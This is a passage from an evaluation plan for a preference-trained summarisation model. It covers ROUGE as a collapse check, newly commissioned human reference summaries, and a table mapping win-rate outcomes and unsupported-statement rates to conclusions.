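The team uses ROUGE only to detect collapse. For 200 of the articles, it commissions new reference summaries from people who have read the article and know who the summary is for. Using chosen responses as references would reintroduce the training raters' preferences into the test, and references written by a language model would favour models that write like it. If the ROUGE score falls more than 40% below the starting model's, the team reads 50 outputs before going further. The exact threshold is a matter of judgement. ROUGE-1 fell by 25% in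 Yu, Qiu and Fu's experiment without clear damage, while BLEU fell by more than half when Song and colleagues removed PRO's supervised term. The team should also count repeated summaries to catch a model that writes the same text for every article.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The new model wins at least 53.5% against both opponents, with no meaningful rise in unsupported statements | The claim holds for these readers and articles |
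| It beats only the starting model | Further supervised training may explain the gain |
| Its advantage disappears among summaries of similar length | Readers mostly preferred longer summaries |
| It wins, but unsupported statements become clearly more common | The result counts against the method, whatever readers preferred |
| The 95% interval for its win rate against the starting model includes 50% | The team has not shown a gain |
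| That interval lies entirely below 55% | A gain worth reporting is unlikely |

The 53.5% is roughly the lowest win rate that would be statistically significant with 800 decisive comparisons. ROUGE is not in the table because a rise or a moderate fall in it would not change any of these conclusions.
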